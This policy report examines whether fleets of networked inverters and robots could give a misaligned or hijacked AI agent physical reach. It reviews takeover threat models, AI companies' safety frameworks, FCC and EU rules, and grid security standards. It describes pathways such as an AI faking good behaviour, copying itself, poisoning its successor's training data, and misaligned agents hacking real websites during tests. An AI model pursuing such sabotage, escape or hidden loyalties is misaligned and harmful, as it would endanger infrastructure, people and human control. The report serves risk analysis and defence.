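In February 2026 the review concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because agents could not work alone for long. That reason is out of date, since OpenAI's models typically worked unaided for 15 hours or more to break into the Zero Energy test network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated the overall conclusion in August, but it cited the same review, so it is not independent support.

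Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", a judgment about the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The eight properties did not include control of physical machines, and the newest systems covered dated from mid-2025.

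Essays on AI takeover tend to include just as little detail about physical devices. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave the physical pathways unspecified. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an AI that fakes good behaviour, copies itself and compromises the systems meant to shut it down, but its short account does not explain what would then happen in the physical world.

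RAND's second study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), had players deal with hijacked machines. In four tabletop exercises, a total of 50 analysts and current or former officials played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories. Because the scenario assumed that agents could do all this, the exercises are evidence about the government's readiness but not about how likely such an attack is.

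The players wanted to shut down the riskiest devices without shutting down everything, but they did not know whether the government could do this. The government would need help from the manufacturers, many of them foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into devices. A switch that worked remotely would help in a crisis, but it would also be another channel for an attacker to take over.

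### What the AI companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that would irreversibly raise the risk of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used inside major AI companies, where they could influence the training of their successors, and perhaps later to models in government and other high-stakes settings. It could therefore eventually cover an agent that manages a power company's devices, but the policy's table of thresholds mentions energy and robotics only as fields where AI might speed up research.

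Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight pathways for sabotage, none of them about physical devices. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it focused on its own offices and major governments because it expected its model to have the most powerful means of acting there. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also covers vulnerabilities that a model plants in critical code, which could include firmware if a manufacturer used the model to write it.

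The pilot report found that the evidence about Claude Opus 4 gave strong reassurance against harm that would require long, reliable work without detection, but less against harm from "one-off actions". This difference matters for device fleets because an agent that already managed a fleet could do damage with a single bad command, without having to deceive anyone for months. Anthropic has since raised its overall rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest assessment.

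Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models that help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm. It has another for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out them significantly undermining human control. Neither threshold mentions robots, grids or fleets, but an attack on a vendor cloud could still fall under the cyber threshold, which covers any kind of target.

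Thresholds for hacking skill would miss an agent that does not need to hack because a manufacturer has already given it control of its fleet of devices. Google lists limits on what a model can access among its possible safeguards against misalignment, but another company that deploys the model decides which machines to connect to it.

### The argument from physical reach

Vermeer and colleagues describe robots as "the arms and legs of a cyber-physical body" for which AI could eventually supply the brain. Their argument has four steps:

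1. A misaligned AI is software, so it needs people or machines to act for it in the physical world.
2. Networked machines can do this.
3. Remote commands and updates let one party change many machines at once.
4. The number of updatable machines therefore affects how dangerous a misaligned AI could be.

Having no body limits an AI less than it may seem. Software can steal money or erase data without moving anything, and an AI could pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it.

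Software can act through machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of Stuxnet, a malicious program that took over the controls of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and physically damaged them. It reportedly put about 1,000 of them out of use. AI is not known to have been involved.

Most networked machines can do little of the work that human hands do. An inverter can control the flow of power but can't handle objects, and Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked robot vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Their worst cases involve robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A robot without that computing power would need a connection to a model running elsewhere, and defenders could cut the connection.

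The claim about mass control is well supported for simple commands, as Enphase's change of settings in Hawaii showed, but weaker for complicated work. Vermeer and colleagues describe an attacker as one update or hack away from a wide variety of physical actions, but breaking a fleet is much easier than putting it to work. An attacker might only need to corrupt a fleet's firmware to break it, but would need software that could handle thousands of different buildings to use robots as a workforce. In the public attacks on groups of devices, intruders disabled the devices or used them as ordinary computers, but never gave a whole fleet a new physical job.

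The size of the largest fleet that one party can reach, and what each machine can do, matter more than the number of machines in the world. Vermeer and colleagues point out that the world's mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones together far outnumber the US federal civilian and military workforce, but nobody can update all of these machines through one channel. It also matters whether the machines' effects add up, as they do for inverters on one grid but mostly not for robots in different towns. More machines would give a misaligned AI more opportunity, the last of the International AI Safety Report's three conditions, but would not make it more capable or more inclined to cause harm.

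### Objections and replies

An AI that caused a blackout might cut off its own electricity and computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that wanted to keep running would deliberately cause a long, worldwide blackout, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would cause a regional one. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, so a model in a German data centre could have kept running.

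An AI might also survive by copying itself elsewhere beforehand, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, though the evidence is mixed. The International AI Safety Report found that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of self-copying, with conflicting results. The objection also applies only to an AI that wants to survive and foresees the blackout. A hijacked agent might be acting for an outsider who does not care what happens to it, and an agent that sent a bad setting by mistake would not have planned a blackout.

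Robots also depend on people for charging, repairs and spare parts. Vermeer, lead author of RAND's robot paper, made a similar point about AI in general in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American essay on a separate study of human extinction. His team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. They thought this would be immensely hard but not impossible.

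Upkeep matters much less if the aim is brief disruption, because a robot can cause disruption for a few hours without spare parts. Robots that could build and repair one another would further weaken the objection about upkeep. In RAND's exercise, AI agents took over factories, but an agent that controls a factory's computers would still need to keep the factory supplied with materials and in working order.

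The public record strongly supports the view that states and criminals are a more immediate danger than autonomous AI. People carried out the attacks on Viasat's modems and the Polish wind and solar farms. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises AI safety researchers for describing loss of control vaguely and paying too little attention to AI-powered cyberwarfare. Vermeer and colleagues would partly agree, since their most catastrophic scenarios mainly involve states or similarly powerful groups.

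Players in RAND's exercises identified several defences that would work against any attacker, including strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure, isolating compromised data centres, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The rest of the response depended on who was responsible. The players said they would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war but would need China's rapid cooperation against a rogue AI, and they did not think they could do both.

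There is also some evidence that agents can attack computer systems without a hostile person directing them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that misaligned agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies, and Anthropic has described a model that took offensive actions on the real internet during tests that should have been isolated from it. Prioritising states and criminals makes sense, but a manufacturer that gives an agent control of its fleet also has to consider the agent itself as a possible attacker.

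The strongest objection to the argument about numbers is that an AI might gain more from money or persuasion than from machines. An AI that could pay people would have help from hands far more capable than any robot's, and it would not need updatable devices. Anthropic's focus on AI companies and governments fits this view, since an AI could gain more lasting power by influencing its successors or a government's decisions than by switching off inverters. But recruiting thousands of people takes time, and any of them might report it, whereas an agent that already controls a fleet can use it without persuading anyone. An AI could also combine the two routes, since it might need to deceive only one employee to gain access to a fleet.

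### Disruption, coercion, distraction and control of production

How much these objections matter depends on what the AI is trying to achieve, which accounts of takeover often leave vague. Four aims would require very different things from the machines.

Disruption means stopping something from working. An attacker can do this with existing fleets and needs to control them only briefly. The scenario Vermeer and colleagues call a robot insurgency is mostly disruption on a very large scale, with attacks on infrastructure and people.

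Coercion means using a threat to make people do something. Vermeer and colleagues mention extortion and the intimidation of officials and their families. An attacker would have to keep control of the machines after revealing the threat, and owners could disconnect them. The victims would also have to believe that the threat would end if they gave in. Coercion through a vendor cloud is therefore harder to sustain than disruption, especially if the manufacturer can fix the vulnerability in a day, as Sungrow did.

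Little published work covers attacks on devices as a distraction, but RAND's exercises give some idea of how much attention such an attack could absorb. The players spent much of the first round debating who was responsible, and discussed preparing for conflict with China around Taiwan before they learned that AI agents had caused the attack. The agents in the scenario had no known motives, so the players were confused rather than deliberately distracted.

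Lasting control of production would mean running power stations, factories and repair work without people's consent. This aim best fits the strict definition of loss of control, because an AI that no longer needed people would be much harder to stop. Current devices are least useful for this aim, since millions of hijacked inverters could not make replacement parts, and robots that need people to maintain them could not take over maintaining everything else. However, an AI that already had such control would be under no time pressure, so the slowness of early robots would not protect people indefinitely.

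Installing more inverters therefore mainly raises the possible scale of disruption. A larger number of capable, general-purpose robots could eventually matter for production too, if they could also maintain themselves.

### Loyalties that people plant

An AI model or a robot's software has a hidden loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it secretly serve their own interests over its operator's. That intent distinguishes a hidden loyalty from accidental misalignment. Unlike an ordinary hijacking, the loyalty is in the product before the operator starts using it.

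The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that people might design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they think less human control would be better. According to the report, it is very uncertain how common such motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems this way.

Anthropic's policy addresses this possibility most directly in its recommendations for AI that can automate research. Under these recommendations, developers should show that even insiders with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. They should also show that nobody has deliberately or accidentally trained a model to have dangerous goals, or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development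 work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour and training data. Google lists checking training data for signs of tampering as a possible security measure.

An AI could also plant the goal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a misaligned agent working on AI research could backdoor its successor by poisoning the training data. The planted goal would then have arisen by accident in training, and an investigator who looked only for a disloyal employee would miss the cause.

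Vermeer and colleagues worry that if Chinese companies became the main suppliers of robots, China might gain "robot insider threats, at scale". They are warning about dependence and present no evidence that any manufacturer has planted a hidden loyalty in its robots. The closest documented case among inverters is probably Deye's authorisation check, but those inverters displayed a message explaining why they had stopped, whereas a hidden loyalty would give the owner no such notice.

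Code signing protects no better against a loyalty that the manufacturer planted or failed to notice than against a compromised coding agent. An inspector who obtains conventional firmware can at least examine its instructions, even if slowly. But an AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can simply read, so a tester might have to find the exact situation in which the loyalty affects that behaviour.

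## US and European restrictions on foreign inverters and robots

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made inverters and mobile robots from the American market. European authorities have so far focused more on limiting public funding and remote access. Both approaches mainly target hostile governments and the companies they could pressure. They would also block some of the ways a compromised AI agent could reach a fleet of these devices, but not the route through an American or European manufacturer.

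### How the FCC's ban works

The FCC, the US communications regulator, has power over inverters because nearly every product that emits radio-frequency energy, even unintentionally, needs its authorisation before going on sale. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get this authorisation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The list originally named particular companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-made products, beginning with drones and consumer routers.

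Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC has to list equipment that national security agencies judge an unacceptable risk, and it does not choose the equipment itself. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC two such determinations on July 27, and the FCC published its decision the next day.

The determination on inverters warned that foreign firms could switch the devices off or use them to collect data, and that others could use the remote connection for a cyberattack. The determination on robots warned that hostile parties could spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". Both also objected to dependence on foreign supply chains. That objection would apply even to a perfectly secure inverter, so the ban is partly an economic measure.

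The ban applies regardless of the manufacturer's nationality, so a new inverter from a German factory needs an exemption just as one from a Chinese factory does.

In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) said that shops can keep importing and selling models it has already authorised, and that owners can keep using the equipment they have. The FCC's decision also does not restrict federal government purchases, although other laws may.

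A manufacturer can ask for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a device or class of devices. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, can grant one for inverters or robots, while the Department of Homeland Security can grant one only for inverters. According to Wiley, applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. A foreign manufacturer therefore can't get an exemption just by proving its product is secure.

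### Which robots the ban covers

The FCC's full definition covers much more than the humanoids and quadrupeds mentioned in its fact sheet. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*, the main conditions are that a robot weighs more than 2 kilograms and has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for functions such as navigation or remote control. An FCC official confirmed that robot vacuums qualify. Warehouse vehicles that follow fixed paths may qualify too, according to the law firm Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*.

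The minimum connection speed makes more sense for spying than for sabotage. Live video needs a fairly fast connection, but a command to stop needs almost no data. Even a 100-megabyte firmware file would take a little over two hours at 100 kilobits per second, half the minimum. This weakness probably matters little in practice, since Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and mobile connections all meet the minimum.

The FCC's Covered List entry for foreign-produced robots excludes fixed industrial robots, such as the arms on factory production lines, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). It also excludes road vehicles with network connections, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices, and drones, which already have their own entry on the list.

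Evan Beard, chief executive of the American robot-arm maker Standard Bots, wants the FCC to cover fixed arms as well. He argues that they also combine sensors, a network connection and moving parts, Manufacturing Dive reported. His company would benefit from the rule, but the technical point is sound. An attacker who corrupted the firmware of a factory's arms could stop production even though the arms are fixed in place.

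The law firm Sidley (2026) points out that the FCC's rule excludes vehicles of any weight, while the Commerce Department's separate restrictions on connected vehicles cover only those up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). A heavy bus, such as the Yutong bus that Ruter tested in Norway, could therefore fall outside both rules.

### The waiver that keeps updates flowing

Without an exception, listing the devices could have made those already in use less secure, because manufacturers would have been unable to fix their flaws. Rules that took effect in December 2025 bar manufacturers from making even minor changes to equipment on the Covered List, including firmware changes to models that the FCC authorised before listing them.

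The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued on the same day as the ban, provides that exception. Previously authorised inverters and robots can receive software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least January 1, 2029. These include security patches and updates that keep a device working or compatible with other software. The FCC issued a similar waiver for foreign-made drones about a month after listing them in December 2025.

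The waiver leaves open the update channel that the determinations describe as a danger. A malicious update could use the same servers and carry the same valid signature as a security patch. The waiver covers only protective updates, but manufacturers can generally make minor changes without filing anything with the FCC, so the agency would not normally see the code. The agency would probably discover a harmful update only after something went wrong.

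Closing the update channel would also be dangerous, because any flaw already in the firmware would stay there. Unitree, for example, would be unable to use an update to fix the remaining Bluetooth flaws in its robots. The 2029 cut-off date is early for inverters that stay in service for many years.

The deadline may well be extended. In May 2026 the FCC extended its waivers for drones and routers to 2029, and the responsible office said it would recommend that the full commission consider making them permanent. Wiley reported in late October that permanent rules were still pending. Consumer Reports warned that robot vacuums might stop receiving updates after the deadline, but said an extension was possible.

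### The August revision and later changes

The FCC revised the inverter ban on August 20, after a second determination from the Department of War. The July version covered almost any remotely connected device that converted power between direct and alternating current. According to the FCC (2026), the revised version covers only inverters that operate in parallel with the electricity grid and sometimes supply it with power. The department reasoned that an inverter that can't connect to the grid can cause only local harm.

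That reasoning makes sense for the risk of a large blackout but leaves out some important local uses. For example, many of the off-grid inverters that power railway signals presumably now fall outside the ban, despite the Federal Railroad Administration's warning in January.

The revision made the rule stricter for grid-connected inverters. It included wired connections such as Ethernet as well as wireless ones, and it covered any inverter designed to accept a communication component, even if the component is not installed. Otherwise, a manufacturer might have avoided the ban by selling an inverter without its plug-in communication dongle. Touriño Jacobo (2026), *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones*, reports one view that including wired devices would affect more of the market for large solar farms. However, manufacturers usually lack direct access to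 those farms.

An inverter now avoids the "foreign-produced" label in one of two ways:

- It qualifies for the Advanced Manufacturing Tax Credit, a subsidy for domestic production. The credit's rules restrict material assistance from "prohibited foreign entities", a legal category based on links to certain foreign countries.
- It is made in the United States, and domestic components account for more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% for inverters delivered from 2029.

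The second test measures cost, which is a poor guide to who controls an inverter. Communication hardware may be a small part of an inverter's cost, so a foreign module could easily fit within the remaining 35%. The test also does not cover who owns the factory, writes the firmware, holds the signing key or runs the vendor cloud. A Chinese company could in principle meet it with an American factory and still manage the inverters from China, unless another law prevented this.

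An FCC rule that took effect on October 13 bars some products that contain "logic-bearing components" from companies named on the Covered List, whatever country the finished product comes from. Wiley reported that the FCC had used the rule to block two products with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The rule does not apply to every foreign chip, and it does not cover firmware or cloud services as such.

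In October, the FCC also granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot. This was apparently the exemption for Intel's foreign-made factory robots that TechRadar reported in *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. In November, the router makers Zyxel and EnGenius received Conditional Approvals, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*. Foreign manufacturers can therefore get routers approved, though robots and inverters may face different scrutiny.

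### European limits on funding and remote access

Lithuania has the European law that deals most directly with update channels. In November 2024, its parliament voted to stop Chinese companies, and those from other countries it considers a security threat, from remotely accessing the control systems of solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts. The law applied to new installations from May 2025, and owners of existing ones had another year to comply. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if they cut off the manufacturer's remote access.

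This approach covers equipment already in use, which the FCC's ban does not, and it costs less than replacing the hardware. But it leaves out most homes and small businesses. The German systems on Sungrow's cloud averaged about 31 kilowatts, so a similar law in Germany would probably exempt most of them, even though together they could disturb the grid.

Cutting off the manufacturer's access also doesn't end dependence on its firmware. A local company could install updates by hand, but it would still be installing the manufacturer's code. Installing by hand would give the company time to test each update on a few inverters first, but the tests could miss a hidden function that activated months later.

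In 2026 the European Commission limited EU funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. This can change what developers buy when they need EU money, but it does not directly affect homeowners who pay for rooftop systems privately. It also leaves existing inverters connected to the same cloud services as before.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader measure, a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including electricity. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to it. The existing Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products regardless of where they come from.

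### Arguments for and against banning by origin

The best argument for restricting suppliers is that security testing can't predict what a manufacturer will do later. Inspectors could find every flaw in an inverter and still not know whether a government might order its manufacturer to send a harmful update. Like Deye's shutdown of inverters in 2024, such an update wouldn't depend on a vulnerability that could be patched.

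A rule on origin is also easier to enforce than a rule on firmware. Regulators can usually find out where a factory is, but examining the firmware of every model would be a huge task, and they would have to examine each update too.

Speed is a third advantage, though critics see it as a fault. Goel, Inman and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight describe the Covered List in *Tip of the Spear* (2026) as "brutally fast" and hard to undo in court. They call the FCC the leading edge of a security-driven industrial policy. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez supports protecting American networks but said companies had complained to her of a "haphazard and chaotic" rollout, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FCC rewrote the inverter definition after 23 days, which gives the complaint some support.

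The cost is uncertain. Project DISCO, a publication of the technology trade group CCIA, put it at about $4.4 billion over five years. That estimate covers all the FCC's recent restrictions based on place of manufacture, so inverters and robots account for only part of it. CCIA, which represents companies that would bear some of these costs, argues that products from close allies do not pose the same danger and that a narrower rule would be much cheaper.

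American factories may also be unable to make enough inverters. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*, cited a forecast of 40 gigawatts of domestic production capacity, less than the large solar plants expected in 2026 would need. Imports of authorised models should prevent a sudden shortage, but supply would tighten as those models became outdated, because their foreign-made successors would need an exemption.

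Critics who want a tougher policy point to the equipment already in place. FDD, a Washington think tank, told the FCC in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that companies on the Covered List are still present in the American market through thousands of devices authorised earlier. The same problem applies to inverters. If they last 15 years and owners replace an equal share each year, then by January 2029 owners would have replaced only about 16% of those in use when the ban began, and some of the replacements would be foreign models authorised before the ban.

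### What the rules do about a compromised agent

A product's origin gives regulators at least a rough idea of whether a hostile government might misuse it, but is a much less reliable guide to whether an AI agent is compromised. An outsider can use the same hidden text to hijack an agent in Texas or Shanghai, and manufacturers in both places might use the same AI model. How much the American and Lithuanian rules help depends on where the agent works.

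| Compromised agent | US ban on new foreign-made models | Lithuania's limit on remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Manages devices in a Chinese manufacturer's cloud | Reduces the number of new devices it can reach, but not those already installed | Blocks it from plants above 100 kilowatts |
| Writes firmware for a Chinese manufacturer | Keeps its code out of most new models, but not out of updates to authorised ones | Helps only if somebody tests the firmware before installing it |
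| Manages devices in an American manufacturer's cloud | No effect on American-made devices | No effect |
| Controls one home for its owner | Little effect, since a domestic device could accept the same commands | No effect |

The exception for domestic inverters matters because an agent with the permissions that Enphase, an American company, used in Hawaii could make a harmful change to a whole fleet just as quickly. Domestic inverters do not need Conditional Approval, so the process might not catch this risk even if reviewers examined manufacturers' update systems closely.

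Where a device is made also doesn't always show who controls it. A new Sol-Ark model made by Deye in China needs an exemption, but Sol-Ark says it uses its own platform, so an agent in Deye's cloud might have no direct way to command the device.

The ban could increase the damage that one compromised agent could do if it left fewer manufacturers, each controlling a larger share of new inverters. The FCC's test for whether an inverter counts as domestic does not require better security.

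## What grid and robot security standards assume about the attacker

Technical security standards cover what rules on origin leave out, such as how a device checks its updates and who can command it. In North America, the binding standards mostly apply to companies that run large power plants and transmission lines, while home equipment has mainly voluntary guidance. In the EU, broad binding rules will cover home inverters and many robots from December 2027. Most of these standards date from when only people carried out attacks, and some of their methods work only if the attacker is human.

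### NERC's size thresholds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. NERC's security standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), bind the companies that own or operate parts of the bulk electric system, which is roughly the transmission grid and the larger plants connected to it, but not equipment manufacturers.

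A company's duties depend on how much harm its computer systems could do. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which FERC (2026) approved in March, sorts these systems into high, medium and low impact. A control centre that balances supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation is high impact. A system at a power plant is medium impact if it could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts of the plant's output within 15 minutes. A large plant can therefore remain low impact if no single system could disrupt that much of its output. According to Power Magazine, an earlier version also used 1,500 megawatts as the medium threshold for generating companies' control centres.

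For medium- and high-impact systems, the CIP standards require multi-factor authentication for remote users, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. Companies also need a security plan for buying equipment. Before installing new software, they must check who made it and whether anyone has altered it, if the supplier offers a way to do so. Low-impact systems have much lighter requirements, and small equipment has none.

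| Equipment | NERC's security rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plant with a shared system that could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more | Medium-impact rules |
| Smaller plant within the bulk electric system | Low-impact rules |
| Inverter-based plant below that system's limits, but of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (about 20 megawatts) and connected at 60 kilovolts or more | Registration and eight other standards, but no CIP rules |
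| Home solar, batteries and car chargers, and the companies that control them in bulk | None |

The third group of plants, which NERC calls Category 2, is new. Their owners and operators had to register by May 15, 2026, according to NERC's FAQ *Inverter-Based Resource (IBR) Registration Initiative*. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP June 2026 Update Letter* (2026) confirms that eight standards have applied to them since that date. *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists the eight that NERC had proposed. They cover matters such as voltage control and data for grid models, and none is a CIP standard. Equipment on local distribution lines, which includes nearly all rooftop solar, does not have to register.

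Counting capacity site by site misses the combined capacity of a fleet. If each home battery can supply 10 kilowatts, a manufacturer's cloud connected to 150,000 of them controls 1,500 megawatts, the medium-impact threshold for a plant. Yet no single home comes near any of NERC's limits, and the manufacturer is not a power company.

NERC already adds up power across many locations in one case. Under CIP-002-8, an automatic load-shedding system is medium impact if it can cut off 300 megawatts or more under common control, even though the customers may be spread across a region. Regulators could likewise classify vendor clouds by the total power they control, but would need legal authority over the manufacturers or the companies that use the clouds.

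### New rules for low-impact systems

FERC has been tightening the rules for the lowest tier. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes CIP-003-9, which extended controls on suppliers' remote access to cover low-impact systems. Companies must be able to tell when a supplier is connected, cut off the connection and detect malicious traffic in it. FERC gave them three years to buy and install the equipment, so the rule took effect only on April 1, 2026, according to Utility Dive.

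Its successor covers all remote users. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) requires companies to authenticate these users, protect their login details in transit and look for malicious traffic to and from each site. The order took effect on May 26, but a separate plan sets the date by which companies must comply. It will apply to about 1,673 companies, and FERC estimated the cost at $33,938 for a small one.

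FERC made the change because a coordinated attack on many low-impact sites could do far more harm than an attack on any one of them. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the rule requires companies to detect an intruder but sets no deadline for responding. FERC replied that companies already need incident response plans and that NERC was working on better guidance. The objection is stronger if the intruder is an AI agent, because the agent might reach the industrial control network before a small company reads the alert. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, AI models got there in just over 16 minutes.

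In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), NERC acknowledges that most of the grid's operational technology now falls outside the medium- and high-impact rules, and that the share inside them is shrinking. NERC also found that perhaps nearly all new power plants allow remote access, often by outside companies that it does not regulate. Even under the latest rules, multi-factor authentication is only a suggestion for low-impact systems, though NERC wants to require it more widely. For car chargers and companies that aggregate distributed energy resources, NERC recommends only continuing to monitor the risk.

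Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that NERC is exploring a parallel set of "100-series" standards, better suited to cloud services and outside suppliers. These would apply to companies registered with NERC, so an inverter manufacturer that only serves homeowners would presumably still not be covered.

### Voluntary guidance for small inverters

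Three documents deal more directly with the security of small inverters, but none is binding by itself. IEEE 1547.3, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2023, covers distributed energy resources, including their access control, cryptographic keys and software updates. It is a guide, the weakest of IEEE's document types, so it suggests approaches without requiring them. A utility or state regulator could require parts of it for connection to the grid.

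UL 2941 is more useful to a buyer because a laboratory can test equipment against it. The certification company UL Solutions and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory released it in 2023 as an outline for testing the security of inverters, chargers and similar equipment. Certification is voluntary unless a buyer or regulator requires it. By contrast, an inverter in most of the United States needs electrical safety certification, in practice, to connect to the grid.

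NIST's smart inverter guidance, completed in December 2024, makes seven recommendations for owners and installers, including changing default passwords, limiting each user's permissions, keeping logs and switching off unused features. It also describes the security functions that manufacturers should provide. An owner who follows all seven recommendations can still depend on the manufacturer's cloud. Owners of Sungrow systems depended on it when an outsider gained access to the administrator accounts.

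*Recommendations for Solar Energy Cybersecurity*, a short sheet by Sandia National Laboratories, the Solar Energy Industries Association and NERC, gives the most specific advice on updates. It recommends that manufacturers sign every update and require several people to approve its release. It also reports weaknesses the organisations had seen in solar equipment, such as unauthenticated updates and shared accounts from which administrators could not remove people who had left the company.

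Some general consumer laws do bind manufacturers. Since 2020, for example, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features, which can mean a unique password for each device. Unique passwords help against the kind of break-in that damaged the Polish farms, but do little to stop an attack through the manufacturer's own servers.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader than any of the American rules because it covers most products that connect to a device or network, regardless of size, including home inverters and robot vacuums. The main exceptions are products with their own security rules, such as cars and medical devices. The Act binds manufacturers and, to a lesser degree, importers and distributors.

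The Act requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must protect software against unauthorised changes and provide security updates for the product's expected period of use, normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must offer security updates separately from new functions, so an owner could fix a flaw without also accepting a new AI assistant.

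Under the Act, the manufacturer's cloud counts as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The faulty permission check that exposed DJI's vacuums was in such a cloud. If the Act had fully applied, DJI would have had to treat the faulty check as a flaw in the product, even though the vacuums' firmware was not at fault.

From September 11, 2026, manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. The remaining requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Devices sold before then are exempt from those later requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, so millions of existing inverters won't have to meet them. Devices with a radio connection to the internet have had to meet narrower EU security requirements since August 2025.

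The Act lets manufacturers assess most ordinary products themselves. It requires stricter checks for certain listed higher-risk types, but these don't include ordinary solar inverters. This leaves fleets exposed, because an inverter that looks unimportant in one home may be one of several hundred thousand connected to the same cloud service.

### How IEC 62443 ranks attackers

IEC 62443 is the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems. It is voluntary, though contracts often require it. A company divides its plant into zones of equipment with similar risks, according to the IEC, which publishes the series. The company then gives each zone a target security level, which describes the attacker that the zone should withstand.

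PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* summarises the IEC 62443 security level definitions. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 protects against an intentional attacker with simple methods, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 assumes sophisticated methods, knowledge of industrial systems, and moderate resources and motivation. Level 4 assumes the same methods and knowledge, but with extensive resources and high motivation. OT Security Notes' *IEC 62443 SL Mapping* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists disgruntled employees as typical attackers at level 2, organised criminals at level 3 and states at level 4.

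The part of IEC 62443 that covers components requires a device at security level 1 only to be updatable, but from level 2 the device must also verify that an update is authentic and unaltered before installing it. The ISA Security Compliance Institute, which created a certification programme based on the standard, recommends level 2 as the minimum in *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024). The Polish attackers installed corrupted firmware on controllers whose owners had not switched on such a check.

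### Accidents and adversaries

Industrial companies use "safety" for protection against physical harm and "security" for protection against people who misuse computers. The two overlap, but safety engineers mostly calculate the odds of accidents. If a robot has two sensors that detect people, and each fails independently on one occasion in 1,000, both will fail together on about one occasion in a million. That calculation no longer applies if an intruder alters the software that reads both sensors, because the intruder can disable them together every time.

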